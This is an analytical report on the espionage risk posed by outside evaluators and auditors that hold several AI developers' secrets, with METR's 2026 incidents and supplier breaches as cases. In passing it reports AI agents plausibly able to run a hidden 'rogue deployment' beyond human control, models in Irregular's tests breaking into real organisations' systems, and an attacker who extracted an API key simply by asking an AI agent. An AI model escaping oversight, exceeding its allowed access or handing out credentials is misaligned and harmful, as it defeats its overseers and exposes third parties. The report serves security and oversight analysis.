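# Compliance intermediaries for AI developers as targets for espionage

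## What an intermediary would hold and how concentration changes the risk

A compliance intermediary is an outside body that sees confidential material from several AI developers and reports whether each of them keeps its commitments. It could be a private evaluator (an outside organisation that tests developers' models), an audit firm, a government institute, or an association that the developers set up themselves. Its most important clients would be frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models. These companies compete hard with one another, and an intermediary lets them check on each other without opening their files to each other. But one break-in or one disloyal employee at the intermediary could cause a correlated loss, in which several developers lose secrets at once because the same body failed.

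Suppose two developers have each promised not to release a model that can help with serious cyberattacks until certain safeguards work. Each wants proof that the other is keeping the promise, because a company that waits while its rival launches will lose customers. But the proof consists largely of test results for unreleased models, and a rival who reads them learns how strong the next model is and roughly when to expect it. Competition authorities may also treat an exchange of launch plans as a sign of collusion. An intermediary can read both developers' evidence and tell each only whether the other complied.

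Developers have become more open to outside checks during 2026. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, describes a proposal by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, to give outside teams "employee-like access" to verify a company's safety practices. OpenAI backs the FRONTIER Act, a US House bill that would require frontier developers to embed outside evaluators in their development process. The Center for Democracy and Technology, in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), says that outsiders have fewer conflicts of interest than a company's own staff, but warns that tests often fail to measure what the assessors want to measure. This matters for security because an evaluator who does not fully trust a test has good reason to ask for more, such as the training records or a version of the model without its safeguards.

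### What a thief could take

Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are the most valuable item. Anyone who copies them can run the model and remove its safeguards by further training, without paying for the original training run. An intermediary can also do without weights more easily than any other item, because an evaluator can usually send its questions to a model that stays on the developer's machines. Such access is still worth money on the black market. A thief with an evaluator's login to an unreleased model could use the model for hacking before defenders have had time to prepare, or collect its answers to train a competing model. The developer can at least monitor the account and close it, which is impossible with stolen weights.

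Architecture and training methods are harder to value. A method that took a year of failed experiments to find may fit on a page, so it may be easier to steal unnoticed than a file of weights, which is huge and may set off alarms when moved. A thief inside an intermediary could also compare methods across several developers and see which ideas all of them had settled on. Soviet intelligence made a similar comparison when two spies separately supplied the American plutonium bomb design, and the second copy gave the Soviet leadership confidence that the first was not a plant. But much of the skill in training models is practical judgement that nobody writes down, so a stolen document is worth most to a thief who already employs good researchers.

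Test results and release dates lose their value within months. Until then, they interest both rivals and share traders, since Google, Meta and Nvidia are listed companies and a failed safety test or delayed launch can move a share price. An intermediary therefore has to expect attacks from ordinary criminals as well as spies. Incident reports, which describe failures of a model or safeguard, stay useful for longer. They can be used to embarrass or sue a company, and sometimes to reproduce the failure.

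Unlike everything else on the list, known security weaknesses and credentials (passwords, keys and other means of logging in) are valuable mainly as a way into the developer's systems. Even if an intermediary has never had access to a model's weights, a list it keeps of the developer's unpatched security weaknesses could help a thief steal them.

### Who holds it in December 2026

Private evaluators already hold some of this material. METR has access to four AI developers and distinguishes several categories of information that they may show it. The British and American governments run institutes that test models before release. Britain's is the AI Security Institute. The American one, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and is now the Center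 for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a request for public comment dated 24 November, uses the new initials.

It has become less clear who in the US government can ask to see CAISSI's material. The administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House and have them answer to the president's science office and the national cyber director, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report by The Information. A month later the Associated Press found, in a story published as PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), that the centre's officials had begun reporting informally to a White House office. A developer that agreed to let a standards institute test its models may not have considered that these other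 offices might see the material.

Other US bodies receive material directly. A June 2026 executive order set up a 30-day window in which developers can give national security agencies early access to their most cyber-capable models. The scheme is voluntary and gives the agencies no power to block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). In October the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers to report incidents (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026).

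External auditors are about to join them. At the end of September 2026 six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with the White House, after a run of AI security incidents that included a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The agreement has four points, centred on independent audits and internal controls, and no means of enforcement. President Trump called it "morally binding", according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. It also had no dates until 3 December, when the task force met the signatories: SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. (Duball lists xAI in place of SpaceX; Elon Musk heads both.)

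*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) sets out a new timetable that gives each company until 31 December 2026 to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each company should have minimum internal standards for those controls in place and should aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. All of this remains voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

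For the risk of theft, the details missing from the agreement matter more than its dates. The companies agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety", according to the White House wording reproduced in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The six companies could therefore each hire a different firm or all hire the same one. "Monitor" suggests continuing access rather than a single visit. The auditors are to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump and AI CEOs sign AI safety pact* (2026), which they could do by reading documents or by testing the model in depth. None of the five published deadlines covers how an auditor must protect what it sees. The companies also have only four weeks between the meeting and the hiring deadline to examine an auditor's defences.

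Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly plan something closer to a single intermediary for the whole industry, with the working name Standards Authority for Frontier AI. They hope to launch it by early 2027, on the model of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory body for US brokerage firms. These details come from unnamed people who spoke to The Information, and Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that her own outlet had not verified them. The project's existence is better established, because OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on a standards body with its competitors, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly advised Trump against it, according to Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies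 have discussed creating their own standards body*.

This authority's appeal as an espionage target depends on its functions, which the founders have apparently not settled. Stan lists standards for testing models before release, rules for reporting incidents, and the certification of outside auditors. A body that only writes standards and certifies auditors needs to hold very little. If it also collects the incident reports, it has a record of every member's failures. *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界, reports that the working group was still debating whether the authority should test models itself, as CAISSI now does. The site gives no source, so the report deserves some caution, but the decision would determine whether one organisation has access to the unreleased models of at least three leading developers.

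Unlike FINRA, the authority would also have no federal supervisor, which matters for its security. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, supervises FINRA. The three developers first wanted federal oversight for their own body too, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, and the current plan omits it. Unless the founders arrange for someone else to inspect the authority's defences, nobody outside it will have a duty to do so. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argued in July that the viability of a FINRA-style regulator would depend on design choices that were then undecided, and outside inspection of the authority's defences is one that still is.

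### Who wants the material

In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Ding had undisclosed ties to technology companies in China when he copied confidential files to a personal account. The files covered Google's AI chips and the systems that link them into supercomputers. Economic espionage under US law requires that the thief intends or knows that the theft will benefit a foreign government or its agents, but not that an intelligence agency recruited him, so the verdict does not prove that one recruited Ding. The case does show that a single insider with legitimate access could take such files out of one of the best-defended companies in the world.

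The second piece of evidence concerns companies more than spies. In September 2026 the US government issued an advisory accusing Chinese AI developers of distilling American models, which means training their own models on the outputs of stronger ones. The US government has a stake in the matter, and distillation is common and not in itself illegal. Still, the accusation suggests that well-funded organisations will work hard to obtain some of what frontier models can do. But someone who can learn a good deal from a released model's answers has less reason to steal from an auditor, except to get at models that have not yet been released.

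### A worked example

This example uses illustrative figures, not data about real companies. Five developers each hold one secret, and each has a 20% chance of losing it to theft in a given year. The thefts are assumed to be independent, so a break-in at one company does not change the chance of a break-in at another. On average, one secret is stolen each year (5 × 0.20). The chance that all five are stolen in the same year is 0.20⁵, or about 0.03%.

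Now suppose all five owners give copies of their secrets to one intermediary, which has a 10% yearly chance of a breach, and that a breach takes everything. A secret stays safe only if neither its owner nor the intermediary is breached, and the chance of that is 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72. The risk to each secret therefore rises from 20% to 28%, and expected losses rise from 1.0 to 1.4 secrets a year. The chance of losing all five rises far more steeply, to about 10%, because one breach of the intermediary is now enough.

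Suppose instead that each developer hires its own auditor, and that each auditor has a 10% chance of a breach per year. Each secret still has a 28% chance of being stolen, and expected losses are still 1.4 secrets. But all five are stolen only if there is a separate breach for each developer, either at the developer or at its auditor, and the chance of that is 0.28 to the fifth power, or about 0.2%. Small auditors may well have weaker defences than one large body could afford. If each has a 20% yearly risk, expected losses rise to 1.8.

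| Arrangement | Risk to each secret | Expected secrets lost | At least one lost | All five lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intermediary | 20% | 1.0 | 67% | 0.03% |
| One intermediary at 10% | 28% | 1.4 | 71% | 10% |
| Five auditors at 10% each | 28% | 1.4 | 81% | 0.2% |
| Five auditors at 20% each | 36% | 1.8 | 89% | 0.6% |

Using separate auditors lowers the chance of losing everything (the last column) but raises the chance of at least one theft (the column before it), because a thief has ten organisations to try instead of six. Which column matters more depends on what the secrets are worth in combination. If the main fear is that a hostile government obtains any frontier model at all, the first theft causes most of the harm, and a single intermediary is safer. The chance of losing everything matters more if the fear is that a competitor catches up with the entire field at once. People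 can therefore agree on every probability in the table and still disagree about whether AI developers should share a single intermediary.

### Where the example is too simple

The intermediary's yearly risk depends partly on how much effort attackers spend, although the calculation fixes it at 10%. Attackers put more effort into more valuable targets, and a body holding five developers' secrets is at least five times as valuable as one holding a single developer's. If the extra effort raises the yearly risk to 25%, expected losses reach 2.0 and the chance of losing everything reaches 25%, both worse than with five weak auditors. The risk also depends on who is attacking. Defences that stop nearly all criminals may do little against a state service, and RAND, a US research institute, uses that difference to grade protection for model weights in its Security Levels.

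Five developers sharing the bill for one intermediary can pay for guards, vetting and isolated networks that no small auditor could afford. If that halves the intermediary's yearly breach risk to 5%, expected losses fall to 1.2, but correlated loss remains a problem. To match the 0.2% risk of correlated loss that separate auditors achieve in the example, the intermediary would need a yearly breach risk of about 0.14%, or one breach in roughly seven hundred years. Nobody could credibly promise that against a determined state, so a design meant to prevent correlated loss has to rely on the intermediary holding less of the developers' secret information.

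Risk falls considerably if the intermediary holds less. If its copies are worth only a quarter of what the developer itself holds, because they include test results but no weights, expected losses fall from the equivalent of 1.4 secrets to 1.1. This estimate fails if the partial copies contain keys or a list of weaknesses. Suppose an intermediary holds that kind of material but none of the developers' secrets, and a breach doubles each developer's own risk for that year to 40%. Expected losses are again 1.1, and the chance of losing all five secrets is about 0.13%, which is four times the figure with no intermediary but far below the 10% with full copies. Holding credentials is therefore dangerous, but on these numbers less so than holding a full set of copies, because the thief still has to break into all five developers.

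Another objection to the example is that the developers may have lost their secrets already. The intermediary adds risk only when a developer would otherwise have kept its material safe. Joining raises the yearly chance of theft from 50% to 55% for a company with weak security, but nearly triples it, from 5% to 14.5%, for a company with strong security. The developer with the best security therefore has the most to lose from sharing, and the others should expect it to be the most reluctant.

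The starting figure of 0.03% is also so low partly because it assumes that thefts are independent. Frontier developers buy similar chips and run much of the same software, and the same intelligence services are presumably interested in all of them. If there is a 2% yearly chance that some shared flaw exposes all five at once, and each company's total risk stays at 20%, the chance of losing everything without any intermediary is about 2%. Joining one raises it to about 12%, a sixfold increase that is still serious but much smaller than the factor of about three hundred implied by the original example. Five auditors would also lose much of their advantage if they all stored their files with the same cloud provider.

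Over five years, with independent thefts and no intermediary, the chance that every developer has lost a secret at least once is about 14%. With the intermediary, it is about 49%. The gap is still wide, but looking several years ahead weakens the case for treating the joint loss as something only an intermediary could cause. However, secrets stolen one by one over five years are mostly out of date by the end, unlike a set stolen on one day.

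There is a respectable case that the added risk is small. The leading developers already trust thousands of employees, contractors and cloud companies, and a few dozen examiners would add only modestly to that number. The examiners need not receive model weights. Much of what they do receive will be worthless in a year, and foreign competitors can already learn from released models by distillation. The alternative to an intermediary may also be worse. Rubio-Licht reports that Musk has called for developers to evaluate each other's models before release, with "three or four of the leading Chinese companies" taking part. A developer worried about its secrets would surely rather show an unreleased model to one outsider than to six or seven rivals.

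The objectors' best case starts from the fact that nobody can undo a theft of this kind. A company that discovers a break-in on its own systems can change its plans, and its competitors are unharmed, but a breach at a shared intermediary exposes the secrets of every leading developer. The developers would also be letting an organisation that loses much less in a breach than they do decide how well to guard those secrets. The benefit, meanwhile, is uncertain. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", such as a duty to fix what the testers find. The September accord imposes no such duty. An auditor needs the same access whether or not its findings are binding, so a thief who breaks into its files gets just as much either way.

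## METR: an evaluator with access to four AI developers

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, already does much of what a compliance intermediary would do. It studies AI agents, models that carry out long computer tasks by themselves, and tries to find out whether the companies building them are on course to lose control of them. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. According to its website, Britain's AI Security Institute is a partner and donor, and the European AI Office pays it for technical advice. Donations cover almost all of METR's costs. It takes no money from AI companies, but they give it large amounts of free credit for running their models.

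In May 2026 METR published its first Frontier Risk Report, which assessed whether AI agents inside four companies could escape human control. METR used the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for the assessment, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). The companies also gave it unpublished information about how they use and monitor AI agents internally and what had gone wrong. METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from a company that was actively looking for it.

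To reach that conclusion, METR needed many of the things a thief would want, and needed them from four competitors at once. METR's law firm says it advised on the project's structure and the negotiation of the agreements (Neal & Leroy, 2026). METR estimated risks, whereas a compliance intermediary would have to rule on whether each company had kept its promises, and so would probably ask for more internal records than METR did.

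### The material METR holds

METR sorts company data into four categories, described in its security update of 31 August (METR, 2026). Two of them include API keys, the strings of characters that let a program access a company's models.

| Category | Information | Keys |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Published | Results and transcripts that are already public | None listed |
| 2. Generic model access | Unpublished results and outputs from public models | Keys to public models |
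| 3. Sensitive model access | Results and outputs from private models; hidden reasoning | Keys to private models, to hidden reasoning, or to models without their usual safeguards |
| 4. Highly sensitive information | Model designs, training processes, release dates, internal incidents | None listed |

Hidden reasoning is the text that a model writes while working towards an answer. Developers keep it from ordinary users, partly because competitors could train their own models on it. The table does not list model weights, so the worst theft from METR would probably involve the business secrets in category 4 or a working category 3 key. Such a key might let a thief use an unreleased model with its safeguards off until somebody cancelled the key.

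METR keeps categories 3 and 4 behind internal barriers and deliberately gives its researchers more freedom with the first two. Even a public model counts as category 3 if the developer has switched off its safeguards for METR, or if a government restricts who may use it. Staff therefore need to know a model's settings as well as its name to file its outputs correctly. Both of the 2026 incidents began in the less protected categories.

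### Confidentiality rules and technical controls

In February 2026, before either incident, METR published an outline of its confidentiality policy. Its six levels range from public information to information that only one project team may see. They cover METR's funding, policy work and relations with developers as well as the models. Staff begin the names of documents and chat channels with the level, so that nobody has to remember it.

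Each unreleased model gets an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". Staff use the codename even when they both know which model it refers to, and they call the company "the playful-panda lab". Only the researchers assigned to an evaluation can send questions to the model or read its answers, and they work in a private copy of METR's software. A thief who takes over one researcher's account should therefore get material from only one of the four developers, much as if each had hired a separate auditor. The codenames protect METR mainly against eavesdroppers. Someone who can already read a model's answers may be able to work out from them who made it.

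The separation is also weaker against anyone who controls an administrator's account, since administrators manage systems that all the teams share. METR enrols those accounts in Google's Advanced Protection Program, which applies stricter login rules.

Much of the policy concerns ordinary carelessness. METR warns its staff about calendar entries that appear on meeting-room screens, rooms with poor soundproofing, and bets on public prediction markets where they may have inside knowledge. It also warns them against confirming that METR lacks access to something, because a series of such denials would reveal what it does have. New employees practise with a colleague who asks them awkward questions, and METR keeps a log of slips and near-misses.

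These rules reduce the damage an insider could do, because each person knows less. But METR acknowledges that it designed them mainly to prevent leaks in conversation and through its computer systems. It checks the backgrounds and references of new hires, but a state intelligence service could approach an employee years after those checks.

METR staff must log in using FIDO2, a standard that ties the login to a physical security key or a particular device, so a stolen password is useless by itself. Most services also reject any device that METR has not approved in advance. METR decides which programs can run on its computers. Requests to models go through its private network and then through an internal server that checks the permission for each one. A central monitoring system collects activity records from most platforms, looks for signs of a break-in, and escalates any alert left unresolved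 for twelve hours. METR encrypts some sensitive documents so that only approved devices can decrypt them.

These are serious defences for an organisation of about thirty people, METR's size in 2025. But most of them protect machines and accounts that METR manages, and the March theft started on a machine it did not manage.

### What the SOC 2 report covers

METR's February post also mentions a "SOC 2 Type I certification". "Certification" is a loose term, because a SOC 2 report gives an accountant's opinion, after an examination, on how a service organisation protects its systems, using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The firm Insight Assurance signed the opinion on 16 December 2025, and METR's *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025) contains the full text.

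The opinion applies to a single day, 1 August 2025. Insight Assurance judged that METR had designed suitable controls, meaning they would give reasonable assurance of security if they worked as intended. It gave no opinion on whether they did, which would require a Type II report covering a longer period. The audit firm KirkpatrickPrice, in *SOC 2 Type 1 vs Type 2*, advises organisations new to SOC 2 to begin with a Type I and move on to a Type II in the next audit period, so METR followed the usual order. METR's August 2026 update still mentions only the Type I.

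METR's examination also covered security alone, the only one of SOC 2's five categories of criteria that is normally compulsory. It left out confidentiality, which is optional. Sensiba's *Key Elements of a SOC 2 Report*, a guide from another audit firm, describes security, availability and confidentiality as the most common combination for cloud companies. METR's choice is a little surprising because its clients care mostly about confidentiality, although the security criteria do include access rights and encryption.

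Insight Assurance audited METR's main platform for running evaluations. The audit excluded the machines METR's developers use to try out software, accounts not used for live work, and the Amazon cloud services that host the platform. METR reviews Amazon's SOC 2 report each year, so METR's clients depend on a second audit that METR reads on their behalf.

The document is still useful to an AI developer. It shows that METR had written procedures for reviewing access rights every quarter, fixing critical software flaws within three days and testing its incident response every year. METR also protected its partners' data by using codenames and separate teams, and by keeping data only for short periods so that there was less for a thief to take. Less reassuringly, the procedures allowed METR up to three days to remove a departing employee's access, which would be plenty of time for a disgruntled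 insider to copy files.

Neither type of SOC 2 report rates an organisation's defences against a particular kind of attacker, so a developer worried about a state intelligence service cannot tell from METR's report how long METR would hold out against one. A Type II audit with the same scope might also have missed the problem behind the March theft, because the auditors would have examined a different machine.

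### March 2026: the stolen key

In March 2026 a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud machine rented from Amazon. The researcher had no access to data or keys in categories 3 and 4, but the machine held a key to METR's account for public models. The researcher had deliberately made the machine reachable from the internet, with a Google login to keep strangers out.

The application on the machine was "vibe-coded", meaning an AI tool had written it with little human checking. A flaw in the code silently disabled the login, leaving the machine open to the internet for several days. METR suspects that the attacker found the machine by searching public lists of newly registered websites for words related to AI agents. The attacker then asked one of the agents on the machine for its key and got it. After installing a separate login to return later, the attacker used the key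 for three weeks.

The stolen usage would have cost about $600,000 at normal prices, or nearly $29,000 a day. METR lost no cash because the developer had given it the credits for free. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* reports that the developer remains unnamed.

METR gives three reasons why nobody noticed sooner:

- Its staff were used to experiments that consume huge amounts of model time. Large tests of unreleased models also produce many strange error messages, most of them harmless, and staff had become accustomed to those as well.
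- METR's internal dashboard did not show every user the requests that the developer had refused because the account was sending too many.
- No bill arrived, and METR had no means of setting a spending limit on that kind of key.

METR could easily fix the second reason and partly fix the third. The first is harder because an evaluator's ordinary work looks a lot like theft. Both involve sending a model vast numbers of unusual requests. The developer could see the traffic too, but METR eventually recognised the problem and alerted the developer. The developer's power to close the account therefore apparently didn't help for three weeks.

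Once METR understood what had happened, it cut off the researcher's access, stopped the machine and saved a copy for analysis. It also replaced every key stored on the machine and wiped the researcher's laptop. Calif, a security consultancy that METR employs, checked the findings and made its own assessment. METR says the damage was limited to the one key.

The barriers between categories worked here, since a researcher without sensitive access could not lose a sensitive key. It is harder to say how much of that was luck. A colleague with more access and the same habits could have caused a much worse loss, although METR's internal server for model requests should make it difficult to copy a category 3 key to a personal machine. METR later had to clarify its rules on keeping any METR key or data on outside equipment, which suggests that staff had not all understood them in the same way.

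### May 2026: the probing campaign and the faulty query tool

In early May somebody warned METR that hackers were targeting it. The hackers appeared to want money, and METR thinks they may have been looking for access to frontier models. They used AI agents to automate much of the search for weaknesses. METR saw them trying stolen passwords, attempting to obtain login tokens, scanning new services as METR put them online, and sending its staff deceptive messages.

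METR turned off nearly all of its public services. It also suspended its staff's access to sensitive data until it knew how far the attack had gone. This was prudent, but an intermediary that had to approve developers' launches could not do the same without delaying them.

During the same period, METR had accidentally left a security flaw in one of its public websites, where visitors can read transcripts of AI agents at work. The site included a tool that queried a database and by default returned only public records, but a bug let users reach unpublished evaluation data as well. This should have been fairly harmless, because the database was supposed to contain nothing above category 2, but some category 3 outputs had been put there by mistake.

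The attackers came across the query tool in passing before METR knew about their campaign. METR took the tool down along with its other services, then put it back a few days later without noticing the bug. An independent security researcher eventually found and reported the bug. METR removed the tool again and paid the researcher a reward.

METR believes that the attackers never exploited the bug. To steal data, they would have had to find and exploit it, identify the sensitive transcripts and download them, all without triggering an error message. They also made no attempt to reach the tool after METR restored it, which is fairly persuasive evidence because a thief who had found a way into unpublished data would probably have come back for more. However, METR's finding no sign of a theft does not prove that none took place. Its conclusion depends on the records it had of database activity,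 and it increased its logging of database queries after the incidents.

METR did not say which developer or developers the outputs in the database came from, or how many there were. If they came from more than one company, a single bug could have caused a small correlated loss even though METR's project teams had separate permissions, codenames and copies of the software. A database that combines the teams' results can undo that separation if someone loads the wrong files into it. METR first learned of May's two main problems from outsiders, rather than from its own monitoring. One reported the attackers and another reported the bug.

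### What METR changed

METR described both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security as a result. By the end of July 2026, it had made five kinds of changes.

| Weakness | METR's response |
|---|---|
| Keys and data on equipment outside METR's control | Clearer and broader rules for employees and contractors; a security review before researchers put applications online |
| Unusual use that nobody noticed | Alerts on spending where possible; monitoring for odd use of keys; fewer false alarms; more extensive logging |
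| Public tools connected to internal data | A separate environment for public applications, cut off from internal systems |
| Too much for an attacker to aim at | Old systems shut down; keys that expire sooner; narrower permissions; extra security software |
| Too few security specialists | A security lead, with a full-time engineer to follow; more help from Calif, including simulated attacks |

The separate public environment is probably the most valuable of these measures, because a mistake in a public tool should no longer expose internal data, even if the data are misfiled. But METR lists no measure aimed specifically at misfiling, so sensitive outputs could still end up in a store that too many of its own staff can read.

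METR's job advertisements show that it still has security work to do. *Chief Information Security Officer*, an undated METR advert for the head of a new security team, mentions gaps in security that "currently have no owner". METR wanted someone who could defend it against insiders and well-resourced attackers, and offered a salary of up to about $579,000. METR's *Platform Engineer, Application Security* advertises a more technical post, whose duties include fixing a backlog of known vulnerabilities. Most organisations that write software have such a backlog, but METR's would unusually interest a spy because the same platform runs early versions of unreleased models.

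METR can afford these salaries. Donors committed around $71 million to it in the six months before August 2026, according to METR's *Updates*. A small audit firm that wins a contract with one AI developer may find it much harder to compete for the same specialists.

In both adverts, METR also expects growing pressure from "internal agents", meaning the AI systems it runs. An evaluator has to run code written by models whose behaviour it does not yet understand, on infrastructure that also handles other developers' data. In one of eight open-ended challenges for the Frontier Risk Report, METR asked AI agents to hack its own infrastructure. The external auditors that six companies have agreed to hire this month will also take on this risk if they test models themselves rather than only read documents.

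METR's main clients kept working with it after the August disclosure. In September METR published a summary of its pre-release evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. In October it published the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents, one of several projects METR has done from inside developers. These companies may have considered the incidents minor. They may also have had few alternatives, since not many organisations can do this work and still claim independence from the industry.

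### Criminals, spies and the reliability of METR's account

METR named no state in connection with either incident. The March attacker was conspicuous, running up $29,000 of use a day on models that anyone can pay for. The people behind the May campaign also appeared to be after money. A state service interested in category 4 would have behaved differently, perhaps by avoiding anything that showed up on a usage dashboard, or by recruiting a member of staff instead of attacking the computers. The incidents are therefore weak evidence about whether METR could keep out a capable government.

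The incidents do give some indication of the minimum level of threat. Within about three months, ordinary thieves had used one of METR's keys for three weeks and had reached a faulty tool connected to sensitive outputs. The thief in March seems to have been looking for any carelessly built site with an AI key on it, and so did not need to know much about METR. An intermediary for several developers would face the same automated searches from the day it went online, long before any intelligence service took an interest.

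Almost everything known about the incidents comes from METR. ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* and the article in Infosecurity Magazine both rely on METR's update. So does The Stack, a technology news site, which judged that the impact on METR appeared minor. Calif checked METR's findings on the March theft, but METR pays Calif. METR also showed the update to several of the AI companies it works with before publication and made small wording changes at their request.

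There are still reasons to trust METR's account. The companies that saw it in advance had secrets at risk and would presumably have objected if METR had played down a loss of their data. METR also seems to have volunteered some embarrassing facts, including that it had put the faulty tool back online. However, the public learned of the March theft only at the end of August. METR had told the developer whose credit the thief used, but its update does not make clear when its other clients heard.

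These disclosures do not show that METR is less secure than other evaluators. Many organisations that handle confidential models have published nothing comparable, and their clients cannot tell whether they had no incidents, chose not to report them or failed to notice them.

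## Mercor, Braintrust and Irregular: suppliers shared by rival AI developers

Competing AI developers share commercial suppliers as well as evaluators such as METR. In 2026 thieves broke into Mercor, which sells training data, and Braintrust, which sells software for testing AI products. A third supplier, Irregular, measures how well AI models can hack. It left a route to the internet open during its tests, and models from four rival developers got into the systems of real organisations. Outsiders also reportedly gained access to Anthropic's Mythos model through a contractor. Each of these companies had something that a compliance intermediary might also need, though none had the job of judging whether developers kept their promises.

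### Mercor's training data

Mercor recruits experts in fields such as medicine, law and literature to produce data that improves AI models. Its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, according to Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*. To do this work, Mercor has to know something about what each customer wants its next model to learn, which a competitor would also like to know.

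The attack on Mercor began in March 2026, when a hacking group called TeamPCP hid malicious code in LiteLLM, a free software library that connects applications to AI services. The code collected login details from the computers it ran on. It was removed within hours of its discovery, but programmers typically download LiteLLM millions of times a day, and Mercor said it was one of thousands of affected companies.

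An intruder then had access to some of Mercor's systems between 24 and 30 March and downloaded data, according to Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a letter to its experts dated 25 June. Mercor wrote that it had detected and blocked the activity quickly, although the access lasted about a week. The letter confirms the theft of personal information and offers the experts two years of free credit monitoring. It does not mention AI developers' material, but this is weak evidence on whether any was taken, since Mercor was writing to people about their own data.

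Lapsus$, an extortion gang, said it had taken up to four terabytes from Mercor, including source code and database records. It published samples that appeared to contain internal messages, support tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Mercor did not answer Nolan's specific questions about these claims. Reports that the thieves also had datasets and secret project details belonging to Mercor's customers were still unconfirmed in early April. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) described developers' training methods as exposed, which goes further than anything Mercor has confirmed. Lapsus$ had an obvious reason to exaggerate, and Mercor had a reason to say as little as possible.

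Meta paused all its work with Mercor indefinitely after the breach, according to two people cited in WIRED's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After Data Breach Puts AI Industry* (2026). OpenAI continued its projects while it checked whether the breach had affected its proprietary datasets, and said that its users' data was safe, according to Benzinga, which relays WIRED's reporting. The Next Web reports that Anthropic was also investigating. One breach therefore led at least three competitors to check for losses within the same few days. This may have been a correlated loss, though nobody has publicly established that any developer's secrets were taken.

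The data confirmed lost could also be useful to a spy. Mercor's experts have worked on material for unreleased models, so a list of them with personal details would help anyone looking for an insider to recruit. An intermediary's personnel files would carry the same kind of risk, probably a greater one, because its examiners would know more about the developers than a doctor who has written medical questions for Mercor.

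### Braintrust's stored keys

Companies use Braintrust's software to test and monitor their AI products. To run those tests, Braintrust stores its customers' API keys for AI developers' models. On 4 May 2026, after a report of suspicious behaviour, Braintrust discovered that intruders had entered one of its Amazon cloud accounts, which probably gave them access to the keys. The next day it emailed its customers and recommended that they all replace their stored keys, according to SecurityWeek's *AI Firm Braintrust Prompts API Key Rotation After Data Breach*.

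At that point Braintrust knew of one affected customer, and three others had reported suspicious jumps in their use of AI models. Asking everyone to replace their keys was still reasonable, because a copied key works until its owner cancels it, and an owner who still has the original may not notice the theft. Replacing a key is also a small inconvenience compared with having a thief use it for weeks, as happened to METR in March.

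Braintrust is a less direct precedent than Mercor, because most of its customers probably use frontier models rather than build them. Jaime Blasco of the security company Nudge Security told SecurityWeek that the exposed keys likely included those of Box, Dropbox and Stripe. He called tools of this kind a "credential warehouse". An evaluator with keys to several developers' unreleased models holds far fewer credentials, but they are more valuable.

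Braintrust's customers could end their exposure within a day or so by cancelling their keys. Mercor's customers had no similar remedy, since a developer cannot make a dataset secret again once a rival has read it. This supports the earlier calculation, in which an intermediary holding only credentials was much less dangerous than one holding full copies of its clients' secrets. That advantage depends on the intermediary noticing the theft and warning its clients before the thief uses the keys to obtain secrets that cannot be changed.

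### Access to Mythos through a contractor

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would let a limited number of companies test Mythos, a model it considered powerful enough to enable dangerous cyberattacks. A handful of people in a private online forum got access on the day of the announcement, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). Bloomberg relied on documents and an unnamed person familiar with the matter. The group also gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, The Next Web reports.

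According to Reuters' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026), Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through an outside supplier's systems. It had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or gone beyond that supplier. A contractor's employee appears to have been involved. Anthropic's statement confirms the investigation but not every detail of Bloomberg's story, though the story is also supported by a live demonstration, which is hard to fake.

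The members of the forum collect information about unreleased models. They reportedly used Mythos regularly and avoided cybersecurity tasks, so they were probably enthusiasts more than criminals. But if hobbyists can get into a restricted model on the day it is announced, a state service that can pay a contractor's employee should be able to as well. Anthropic could at least shut off the access once it knew. However, it made its public statement in response to a journalist's findings, and it is not clear whether it had noticed anything before then.

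### One fault at Irregular, four developers

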